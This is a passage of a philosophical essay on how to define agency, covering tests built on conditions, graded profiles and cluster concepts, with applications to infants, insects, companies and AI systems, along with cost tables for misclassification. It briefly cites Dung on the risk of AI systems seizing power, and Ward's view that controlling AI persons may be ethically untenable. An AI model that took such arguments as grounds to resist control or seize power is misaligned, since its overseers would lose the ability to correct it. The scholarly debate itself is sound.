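If the board votes separately on safety and affordability and then applies its rule, the company builds the plant, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. Because the decision follows from the company's recorded judgements, we can't always predict what the company will do by asking what most of its directors want, though this doesn't prove that the company has a mind.

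Tomczyk argues that groups can also meet Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions of individuality, asymmetry and normativity, even though groups aren't alive. The living people in a group maintain it, and their interactions produce its norms. A critic could object that the group meets the conditions only because it includes people, just as the garden sprinkler met its conditions only when the boundary included a gardener. But the gardener would be an agent without the sprinkler, whereas no director can build the plant on the company's behalf without the board.

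### Does the test give way, or the intuition?

The locked-in person is the strongest counterexample. If doctors gave a completely paralysed woman a device that let her choose letters by brain activity, she could immediately say what she had been thinking and planning. The device would let her express goals she already had, so we should drop the movement condition. If we counted her as an agent only once the device was switched on, her status would depend on her equipment more than on her goals.

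The infant is nearly as strong a case against requiring language or reflection. It finds a way around the chair, and adults can predict this because they know which toy it wants. Language and reflection matter a great deal to whether someone is responsible for an action, and that separate question may partly explain their appeal as conditions for agency.

It is harder to decide what to give up in the case of the bee. *On Being Simple Minded* rejects the view that only creatures that speak can have minds, calling it poorly motivated, and separates the question of whether bees have beliefs and desires from the question of whether they are conscious. If bees plan, Davidson's language condition is wrong. But if drives explain everything they do, the standard theory excludes them even without that condition, and anyone sure that bees are agents needs a less demanding theory.

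The intuition that companies are agents is weaker than any of the others, and many people would regard calling a company an agent as a figure of speech. A test that excluded companies but gave sensible results elsewhere might be a reason to change our minds about companies.

Defenders of the standard theory can avoid most of these counterexamples by limiting it to intentional agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests treating intentional agency as one central kind among others, which leaves room for the simpler agency of a bacterium. The theory can then settle whether a bee is an intentional agent, but not whether it is an agent at all. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) similarly separates agency from personhood. On Ward's account, a system has agency to the extent that it adapts robustly, across a range of environments, to achieve coherent goals. Self-reflection and an understanding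 of other minds are conditions for personhood.

The strict conditions seem best used to pick out important differences, such as the one between a person who can reconsider a plan and a cat that can't. We can recognize that difference without denying that the cat acts.

### Three conditions for free will

Having free will sounds harder than being an agent, but List argues that some AI systems may meet the conditions for it. There are three, and a system must meet them all:

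- **Intentional agency:** it can act toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

Someone who signs a contract in normal circumstances meets all three, while a sleepwalker does not. List illustrates causal control with the example of raising an arm to vote. The intention to vote "yes" makes the difference if the person wouldn't raise an arm without it, and would raise one with it in other similar circumstances. A knee-jerk reflex fails this condition because the leg kicks whatever the person intends.

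Whether real agents fail the conditions depends largely on how an observer tests for them. Drawing on Dennett, List asks whether the best explanation of a system's behaviour treats it as meeting the conditions. If we can't explain what a system does nearly as well without mentioning its goals and options, we have good reason to think it has them.

This makes alternative possibilities compatible with a deterministic computer. Suppose a program looking for an exit can be in either of two internal states, one in which it will turn left and one in which it will turn right. Anyone who knows its exact state can predict which way it will turn. But if our best explanation of its behaviour mentions only that it is looking for an exit, both turns are possible at the level of that explanation. List holds that possibilities at this higher level are the ones that matter for free will. A language model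 that always picks the most probable token fails Hafez and colleagues' choice condition, but it could still have alternative possibilities in List's sense.

On its own, this condition excludes very little, because a rough description of a hurricane also leaves several paths open. The hurricane is excluded because nobody needs to attribute goals to it. The intentional agency condition therefore accounts for almost all the exclusions. List argues that explaining something as an intentional agent already assumes that it has options. It also seems to assume causal control, since explaining behaviour by a goal treats the goal as making a difference. On this reading, the three conditions are nearly one, so a system that meets the intentional agency condition will rarely fail the other two.

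List still excludes thermostats, because a mechanical explanation of them is at least as good. The same goes for a chess computer, which we can describe as a function that takes each position on the board to a single next move. The chess verdict is less secure, because chess has far too many positions for anyone to write that function out position by position, and List concedes in a footnote that if we need the program's objective to define the function, we may not have got rid of choice.

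Another worry is that a system's free will could depend on how clever its observers are. A language-model agent would seem to lose its free will if engineers found a simple mechanical explanation of it. List can reply that being easy to explain as an agent is only evidence of the capacity, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. A better mechanical explanation would then remove some of the evidence without changing the system. It also wouldn't make an explanation by goals false, since we can explain what people do by their goals even though their behaviour also has an explanation in terms of neurons.

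List's conditions for free will are easier for AI systems to meet than some tests that sound more modest. A bacterium meets Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for minimal agency and no language-model agent so far does, while the reverse might be true of List's conditions. List doesn't require consciousness. List also doesn't require a system to start its tasks without a prompt, and compares one that is waiting for instructions to a hibernating animal.

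### Whether agency is enough for moral standing

A mistake about agency is more serious if being an agent gives something a moral claim on us. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be moral patients, beings that matter morally for their own sake. They base this conclusion on two possible grounds, consciousness and what they call robust agency, which may be possible without consciousness.

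They set aside the broad sense in which a thermostat is an agent and distinguish three grades:

1. **Intentional agency** is the ability to set and pursue goals by means of beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. **Reflective agency** adds the ability to accept or reject one's own beliefs, desires and intentions.
3. **Rational agency** adds the ability to judge whether they are justified and to adopt principles of conduct.

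Intentional agency is roughly what the standard theory describes, and rational agency is close to what Korsgaard describes. Each grade includes the conditions of the one before, so anything that reaches a higher grade also reaches the lower ones.

Long and colleagues give a different moral reason for each grade of agency. An intentional agent has desires, and its life plausibly goes better when they are satisfied. A reflective agent can also care about which desires move it and how it relates to others. A rational agent can make agreements, and in the Kantian tradition it deserves respect as well as compassion.

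The argument from desires most needs defending, since it is supposed to work even if the agent feels nothing. Some philosophers support it with cases of harm after death. They hold that if a novelist wants her last book to appear and her publisher burns the manuscript after her funeral, this harms her, although she will never experience it. But the novelist was conscious when she formed the desire, so the example doesn't show that a being that has never been conscious can be harmed.

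Long and colleagues acknowledge that many philosophers think moral standing requires consciousness, and that basing it on agency is more controversial than basing it on consciousness. One possibility is that a system can have desires without feeling anything, but frustrating them matters only if it feels bad to someone. A chess program that loses a game doesn't seem any worse off. That intuition may depend partly on how simple the program is, though it is hard to see why adding memory and longer plans would change it.

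Or perhaps nothing can have a real desire unless it is conscious. In that case, a system without consciousness doesn't reach even the first grade, and the agency route depends on the consciousness route. List prefers definitions that keep agency and consciousness separate, so that we can ask whether a system makes choices before we know whether it feels anything.

Carruthers points out that if beliefs, desires and plans are enough for moral standing, and insects have them, then insects have moral standing too. He presents this as a challenge to find a principled reason why an individual insect makes no moral claim on us when some "higher" animals do. One could require rationality instead, on the view that we owe duties only to those who can owe duties to us. But Long and colleagues point out that this view excludes infants, so a strict condition again rules out beings whose moral standing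 hardly anyone would deny.

It is much less controversial that a system would matter morally if it were both conscious and an agent. Adding a condition narrows the set of things that qualify, which makes the conditions easier to accept as sufficient but harder to accept as necessary. Someone can therefore agree that consciousness and agency together are enough for moral standing while doubting that both are needed.

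Uncertainty about these questions also has a conjunctive and a disjunctive part. Long and colleagues illustrate this with sentience, the capacity for good or bad experiences. They think it would be reasonable to give a 90% chance that sentience is enough for moral standing, a 50% chance that certain computations are enough for sentience, and a 50% chance that some AI systems will soon perform them. All three have to be true for this route to lead to moral standing, so if they are independent, the chance is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 22.5%. But there are other routes, and any one is enough. If someone gave the agency route an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one route succeeds would be 1 − 0.775 × 0.9, or about 30%.

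In 2024 Long and colleagues claimed only that language-model agents had some key properties of robust agency. One of their examples was Voyager, which controls a character in the game Minecraft, sets its own goals and stores the skills it learns as code. A year later, Ward found mixed evidence on whether language models meet the stricter conditions for personhood, and knew of no tests of whether a system can reflect on its goals and change them as a result. Ward added that if some AI systems are persons, trying to control them may be ethically untenable.

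### What each mistake costs

Long and colleagues warn that denying moral standing to beings that have it may harm those beings on a huge scale, as they think has happened with farmed animals. AI systems could multiply even faster than farmed animals, because training a system takes an enormous amount of computing but running another copy takes far less. They also warn that granting standing to systems that lack it could do grave harm, for example if people gave up something they needed for the sake of a machine with no interests.

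The invented example of 1,000 systems, 100 of them agents, shows how these costs affect the choice of rule. "All three" missed about 27 agents and admitted 7 non-agents, "at least two" missed about 3 and admitted 94, and "any" missed almost none and admitted 439. If wrongly admitting a system costs 1 and missing an agent costs r, then

$$\text{total cost}=r\times\text{agents missed}+\text{non-agents admitted}$$

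The table gives the totals for three values of r, calculated before rounding the number of mistakes.

| Rule | A miss costs the same (r = 1) | A miss costs 20 times as much | A miss costs 200 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | **34** | 549 | 5,427 |
| At least two | 96 | **150** | 654 |
| Any | 439 | 441 | **459** |

Requiring all three conditions is best until a miss is about 3.6 times as bad as a false admission. "At least two" is then best until a miss is 128 times as bad, and "any" is best beyond that. Because "at least two" is best over such a wide range, we don't need a precise value for r to choose it.

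How much worse one mistake is than the other may also depend on the kind of candidate. Long and colleagues think that failing to recognize an animal's moral standing is often far worse than attributing it mistakenly, but that for AI the two mistakes are closer to equally bad. Someone who agreed could reasonably use a looser rule for insects than for software.

The result depends on how common agents are. If only 10 of the 1,000 systems were agents, the best rule would change at about 39 and 1,408 instead of 3.6 and 128, because there would be more non-agents to admit by mistake and fewer agents to miss. Requiring all three conditions would then be best even if missing an agent were 20 times as bad as admitting a non-agent. The calculation also assumes that the conditions err independently and that somebody knows which systems really are agents.

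Failing to recognize an agent wrongs it only if it has moral standing. If moral standing requires consciousness, overlooking an agent that isn't conscious does it no wrong, though it may still be a mistake about safety or the law. The calculation also leaves out responses between full recognition and none, such as studying a doubtful system further before deciding how to treat it.

It also treats every missed agent alike. Which 27 agents a strict test misses depends on what it requires. A test that requires language will miss nearly every infant, and one that requires movement will miss everyone with complete locked-in syndrome. These people can't object to being missed, because they can't speak or move.

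## Degrees, profiles and clusters in place of one fixed list

An account of agency can consider movement without requiring it. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes agency by five dimensions, and a system can score zero or higher on each. He regards people with locked-in syndrome as agents who score high on all of them except the ability to affect the world directly.

| Dimension | What a minimal score takes | What a high score takes |
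|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states and restoring them after a disturbance | Choosing actions by representing what they lead to and how valuable that is |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt | Relying more on learning than on what a designer built in |
| Efficacy | Affecting a physical or virtual environment, perhaps under supervision | Acting successfully on the physical world without help or monitoring |
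| Planning | Having learned that some outcomes are useful as means to others | Making coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons, which takes beliefs | Reflecting on those reasons and endorsing or rejecting them |

Psychologists can distinguish minimal from high goal-directedness in animals. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever for food, and an experimenter then makes the food unappealing. The rat will press less the next time if it represents what pressing leads to, but will carry on out of habit if it has only learned that pressing is worthwhile. Dung would score the first kind of rat higher, but both meet the minimum. He follows Dennett on the minimum, so a system has a goal if ascribing one helps someone predict, understand or control what it does.

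Dung argues for a profile mainly because it gives more information than a yes or no. An account that allows no degrees and grants agency only to humans, or to virtually everything, can't describe how a cat differs from a chess program. Suppose each of the five dimensions had just three levels: none, minimal and high. Dung holds that a system without goals scores zero on the other dimensions too, so there would be one profile for systems without goals and 162 (2 × 3⁴) for systems with them. That makes 163 profiles, compared with the two groups a yes or no allows.

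The drawback is that we can't always say which of two systems has more agency. Dung ranks one system above another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. AlphaGo plans by simulating possible continuations of a game, and a bacterium doesn't plan. But the bacterium acts on the physical world without anyone's help, so neither ranks above the other. If all 163 profiles were equally common, one of two randomly chosen systems would outrank the other only about 29% of the time. Dung accepts this because he doubts that "which has more agency?" is always a meaningful question.

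### Five dimensions, one deciding condition

Dung also says when a flat verdict is correct. A system is not an agent if it falls below the minimum on every dimension. If the letters stand for meeting the minimum on goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, then

$$\text{not an agent}\iff \neg G\wedge\neg A\wedge\neg E\wedge\neg P\wedge\neg I$$

$$\text{agent}\iff G\vee A\vee E\vee P\vee I$$

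The second line follows from the first by De Morgan's laws, so this is a disjunctive test with five conditions. Dung makes minimal goal-directedness (G) a precondition of the other four dimensions, so anything that meets A, E, P or I also meets G. The test therefore reduces to G alone, as Dung points out.

The precondition rules out cases like a robot that chooses its movements at random. Dung admits that, strictly speaking, such a robot might behave autonomously and affect its surroundings. Without the precondition, it would count as an agent. He excludes it because he thinks real independence requires having goals of one's own. This seems reasonable, but it means that the other four dimensions describe agents and don't help decide what counts as one.

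A thermostat probably has a goal by Dung's criteria. Dung denies that a pocket calculator has the goal of calculating correctly, because it doesn't continually seek or maintain any state. A thermostat does maintain a state, the room's temperature, whether the room cools because of the weather or an open window. Dung also requires that ascribing a goal be useful. Someone who knows the thermostat's rule gains little from ascribing one, but an owner who doesn't know the rule gains something, as McCarthy did when his heating went wrong.

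If the thermostat passes, its profile looks much like a bacterium's. Both maintain certain states, act without prompting and affect the physical world, and neither plans nor reflects. Dung acknowledges that the first three dimensions are less useful for comparing animals, because all living things have them to some extent. A profile therefore separates AlphaGo from a cat much better than a thermostat from a bacterium.

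A bare language model seems to pass as well. Dung thinks the best way to predict a sufficiently complex one is to ascribe to it the goal of predicting text accurately. Yet he also says that language models lack autonomy and efficacy and seem to be mere tools, so his rule would allow a mere tool to be an agent.

### Three requirements, then five scales

In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Brinnae Bent applies a conjunctive test before grading systems by degree. Only systems that meet three requirements (environmental impact, goal-directed behaviour and awareness of state) are rated on five scales: environmental interaction, complexity of goals, temporal coherence (keeping track of things consistently over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Each scale has a threshold, an intermediate and an advanced level. Bent uses the scales to measure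 "agenticness" and sets aside the philosophical concept of agency.

The next table applies the three requirements to familiar cases. The verdict on chatbots is Bent's, and the other two follow from the wording.

| Requirement | Thermostat | Self-driving car | Basic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable impact on the environment | Yes, it warms the room | Yes, it moves through traffic | No, it only returns text |
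| Goal-directed behaviour | No, its target is fixed and it makes no plans | Yes, it plans a route and revises it | No, it only reacts to messages |
| Awareness of state between interactions | Hardly, apart from the position of its switch | Yes, it tracks its position and surroundings | No |
| Agent? | No | Yes | No |

The second requirement is mainly what excludes the thermostat, because Bent's definition of goal-directed behaviour already requires planning in several steps. A system therefore needs planning before it can be placed on the scales, and one of the scales then grades its planning. Dung also starts from goal-directedness but means something very different by it. He treats planning as optional and counts a bacterium as goal-directed, while Bent's wording would exclude it if the framework covered living things.

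The planning can be simple. Bent counts an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, citing strategies such as finding its way around and returning to recharge. The vacuum reaches the intermediate level for temporal coherence and autonomy because it stores a map and can work alone for long periods. It is weakest at learning because it can't improve with experience.

A self-driving car would score higher on some scales. Bent puts a delivery robot that adapts its path to obstacles at the intermediate level for environmental interaction, and the car seems to belong there too. But if the car improves only when engineers retrain its software, its learning resembles Bent's threshold-level example, a document classifier that someone retrains periodically.

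That example is strange, because Bent says elsewhere that basic classification systems are not agents. Similarly, the example of threshold temporal coherence is a smart home that maintains temperature settings and remembers recent preferences, but the description doesn't include a plan of several steps. Each example may be meant to illustrate only one dimension. But if systems that aren't agents can reach the threshold level, the bottom of the scale isn't the minimum for being an agent.

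### Measuring the dimensions

Lassiter and Bent have since collected measures for all five dimensions in a survey and a public website, the Agent Compendium. Autonomy can be measured, for example, by how often a supervisor has to step in, goal-directed behaviour by the percentage of tasks the system completes, and temporal coherence by how far the system's internal state has drifted from a reference state.

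One such score, which belongs to environmental interaction, measures navigation. A failed attempt scores 0. A successful one scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path the system took, so a detour lowers the score. The final score is the average over all attempts. Suppose a robot makes four attempts. It takes the shortest path in the first two, takes a path twice as long in the third and fails in the fourth. Its score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4, or 0.625.

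This measures how well the robot finds its way, not whether it is an agent. A robot that gets lost every time scores 0, though it may still be trying to get somewhere. The percentage of tasks completed also measures performance rather than agency. Bent had called for ways to measure when a system crosses the threshold for being an agent, but these scores have no cut-off for this.

The survey also lacks a benchmark for awareness of state, the one of Bent's three requirements that most needs one. Lassiter and Bent list such benchmarks among the things researchers still have to develop. They also note that nobody has said exactly what it takes for an agent to "master" a task, although one of the scales they reproduce depends on that term.

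Some measures appear under more than one dimension. A score for choosing the right tools counts toward both environmental interaction and goal-directed behaviour, and a score for using few resources counts toward both learning and goal-directed behaviour. A system that is good with tools would score higher on two dimensions because of one ability. A measure of how much a system improves after seeing a few examples is listed under goal-directed behaviour but not under learning.

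Even the minimum requirements for agency have become less firm. Bent's test excludes purely reactive systems, but Lassiter and Bent include reactive systems among the common kinds of agent. These systems have rules connecting stimuli to responses and no internal picture of the world. A simple thermostat is more or less one of them.

### The case against any threshold

Symons and Abumusab (2024) argue in *Social Agency for Artifacts* that the ethics of AI would be better off without a sharp line between agents and non-agents. They object to what they call threshold accounts, which set one or more criteria that something must meet to be an agent. They recommend asking what kinds of agency a system has, how much of each, and in which settings.

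The first example is an accident involving a Tesla on autopilot. To decide how much to blame the driver, the developers or anyone else, investigators need to know which decisions the software made. If they assume from the start that the driver was the only agent, they may overlook some of those decisions. They can treat the car as an agent in some respects without blaming it.

Anti-lock brakes are a similar case. Nobody would call the system a person, but it can release and reapply the brake faster than a person could deliberately when a wheel is about to lock. Symons and Abumusab hold that the driver isn't morally responsible for these adjustments, which happen too quickly for the driver to make consciously.

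How well a system performs also depends on context, which a single verdict on whether it is an agent would leave out. A self-driving car may cope well on a motorway but badly in a crowded city, and worse still with local customs. Pedestrians in Lisbon, according to Symons and Abumusab, might expect a car to drive partly onto the pavement to let an ambulance through, but the same manoeuvre could alarm pedestrians in San Francisco.

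These examples show that investigators need detailed information about what a system can do, but not that a threshold for agency prevents anyone from collecting it. Someone could deny that anti-lock brakes are an agent and still record exactly when the brakes released each wheel. The argument works better against people who require human beliefs and intentions and lose interest in a machine when they find none.

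Symons and Abumusab also keep some conditions. They use Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions of individuality, asymmetry and normativity as an account of minimal agency, and argue that a chatbot can count as an individual because a conversation has distinguishable participants. This is closer to lowering the threshold for agency than to abolishing it. They also concede that a yes-or-no answer is appropriate for moral responsibility, because an agent either is or isn't responsible for an action, even if it shares the responsibility with others.

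In reply, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil agree that tests based on adult humans are too strict but want to keep a threshold. They argue that calling something an agent changes how we treat it. For example, someone whose cat likes pushing mugs off tables stops leaving mugs there. They also distinguish relying on machines from trusting agents, and say that if language models only resemble agents, we should keep safeguards in place.

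That is a good reason to care about the verdict, but it doesn't show that there are only two cases. Trust can grow by degrees, as it does when a learner driver is allowed to drive alone, and later at night. Organizations also keep safeguards against people who are undoubtedly agents, for example by requiring two signatures on a large payment.

Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, gives a different reason for grading agency. Longin argues that accounts requiring beliefs and desires exclude all current AI systems, while Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions admit all of them, so neither can distinguish a diagnostic program from a humanoid robot. The claim about the three conditions depends on a loose reading of one of them, normativity. Longin says that AI systems trivially meet it because somebody programmed them to fulfil a goal,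 but Barandiaran and colleagues require that the norms come from the system itself.

Longin proposes a scale with the broad account at one end and the narrow one at the other. One step in between might be the ability to track others' goals and where they last encountered an object, which children can do before they fully understand beliefs. Each step has its own criteria, so a scale like this adds several more thresholds.

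### Cluster concepts

A concept can also lack a fixed list of requirements without being a matter of degree. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein asks what all games have in common. Board games, card games and ball games share various features, but he finds none common to all of them. Many games have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball against a wall and catching it has no opponent. Chess and tennis both take skill, though of different kinds, and ring-a-ring-a-roses takes hardly any. Wittgenstein compares these overlapping similarities to the resemblances among members of a family.

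He also anticipates the reply that games do have something in common, namely that each has at least one feature on a long list. He answers, "Now you are only playing with words." A disjunctive test might pick out all and only the games, but it wouldn't explain why those features belong on the same list.

In *"Art" as a Cluster Concept* (2000), Berys Gaut applies the idea to art and states its logic more exactly. He lists ten criteria, including having qualities such as beauty, expressing emotion, being intellectually challenging, showing great skill and belonging to an established art form. Anything that meets all ten is art, and some smaller combinations are also enough. No single criterion is necessary, but a work of art must meet some of them.

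A k-of-n test is a special case of a cluster test, in which every condition counts equally and meeting any k of them is enough. In other cluster tests, it can matter which conditions something meets. Suppose the conditions for agency are having a goal, adapting, acting on the environment and keeping a lasting memory. An office printer that logs its jobs meets the last two. A completely paralysed person with severe amnesia may meet only the first two. If we require any two conditions, both count as agents, and if we require any three, neither does. To count the person and exclude the printer, we have to give more weight to having a goal or adapting.

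Weights can't reproduce every cluster either. Suppose A and B together are enough for agency, and so are C and D, but A with C is not enough and neither is B with D. If weights a, b, c and d and a threshold t matched this test, a + b and c + d would each be at least t, so the four weights would total at least 2t. But a + c and b + d would each be less than t, so the total would also have to be less than 2t. Since no weights can satisfy both conditions, the only way to state the test is to list the combinations that are enough.

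To show that agency is a cluster in Gaut's sense, someone would have to find, for each proposed condition, a clear case of an agent that lacks it. This is easy for reflection, which infants lack, and for movement, which completely paralysed people lack. It is much harder to name an agent that has no goal. If Dung is right that nothing without a goal is an agent, agency has at least one necessary condition, though the other features could still vary as they do in a cluster.

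Richard Boyd's version, set out in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), adds a claim about causes. In a "homeostatic property cluster", as he calls it, certain properties tend to occur together because some of them promote others or because underlying mechanisms maintain them all. Biological species are his standard example. Tigers resemble one another because they share ancestors, interbreed and live in similar conditions. A tiger born without stripes is still a tiger, and someone who recognizes an animal as a tiger can predict much else about it.

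We need evidence about the world, not just a definition, to show that properties form a cluster of Boyd's kind. Animals provide some. An animal that moves around to find food needs senses to locate it and benefits from learning where it found food before, so natural selection gives us a reason to expect movement, sensing and learning to occur together. But engineers can separate such abilities, as in a chess program that plans without moving or a robot vacuum cleaner that moves without learning.

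Bent suggests that the five dimensions of AI systems support one another. For example, better memory allows a system to model its surroundings in more detail, and better learning allows it to pursue more complex goals. Links of this kind fit Boyd's account, but Bent doesn't measure their strength. Researchers could score many systems on all five dimensions and check whether high scores go together. They could then improve one ability, such as memory, and see whether the others improved without separate engineering. Each dimension would need its own measures, because a tool-use score counted toward two dimensions would by itself make them correlate.

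### Does grading only postpone the threshold?

A critic could say that grading agency or describing it with a profile only postpones the threshold, because someone eventually has to draw a line. A judge applying a law about agents has to decide whether it covers a given program, and an experimenter who wants to know how often agents cheat has to decide which programs belong in the sample.

One reply is that different purposes can use different lines. Age is a matter of degree, but countries set minimum ages for driving, voting and retiring with a pension, and these needn't be the same. To set them, countries don't need to discover the age at which a person is really old. Wittgenstein similarly points out that we can draw a boundary around the word "game" for a special purpose, but that the word was usable before we drew it.

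Dung's dimensions suit this reply because he links different dimensions to different questions. On one view he discusses, a being's interests matter morally if it can reflect on and endorse them, which makes intentionality the important dimension. For the risk that an AI system seizes power, he thinks that goals, autonomy, efficacy and planning all matter, but that the relevance of intentionality is unclear. A line drawn for moral status could therefore depend on entirely different dimensions from one drawn for safety.

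The comparison with age is imperfect in one respect, because age is a single number. A lawmaker who wants to regulate systems with high autonomy and high efficacy has to set a threshold on each scale and then decide whether a system must exceed both or only one. This is again the choice between "all of these" and "any of these", and which is better depends partly on how harmful each kind of mistake is. But the lawmaker can make the choice to serve a stated purpose, without settling what agency is.

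In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) give organizations a way to classify the AI systems they build. For most types of system, they use a conjunctive minimum from Bommarito and colleagues, under which a system has minimal agency only if it pursues a goal, perceives its environment and can act on it. A household thermostat seems to meet all three conditions. To count as fully "agentic", a system must also work in repeated cycles, adapt to feedback and have a defined stopping condition.

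Liu and colleagues make an exception to the minimum for assistants that only retrieve information. They treat action as not applicable to these assistants and require only a goal and perception. This change to the conjunctive test lets in systems that would otherwise fail, but it has little effect on how anyone governs them, because the final risk rating doesn't depend on whether a system counts as an agent.

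The rating depends instead on the system's level of autonomy and on twelve other scores from 1 to 3, for factors such as how sensitive its data are and whether anyone can undo its actions. A single 3 or the highest level of autonomy puts the system in the high-risk tier. Liu and colleagues made this part of the framework disjunctive so that low scores elsewhere wouldn't hide a serious danger. In their illustrative scores, a system that advises people on decisions averages only 1.42 but counts as high risk because it handles regulated data.

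The average never changes a rating, though they say it helps to separate medium risk from low. A system is low risk only if all its scores are 1 and their average is below 1.5, but scores that are all 1 always average 1. Any system without a 3 that averages 1.5 or more has at least one 2, which already makes it medium risk.
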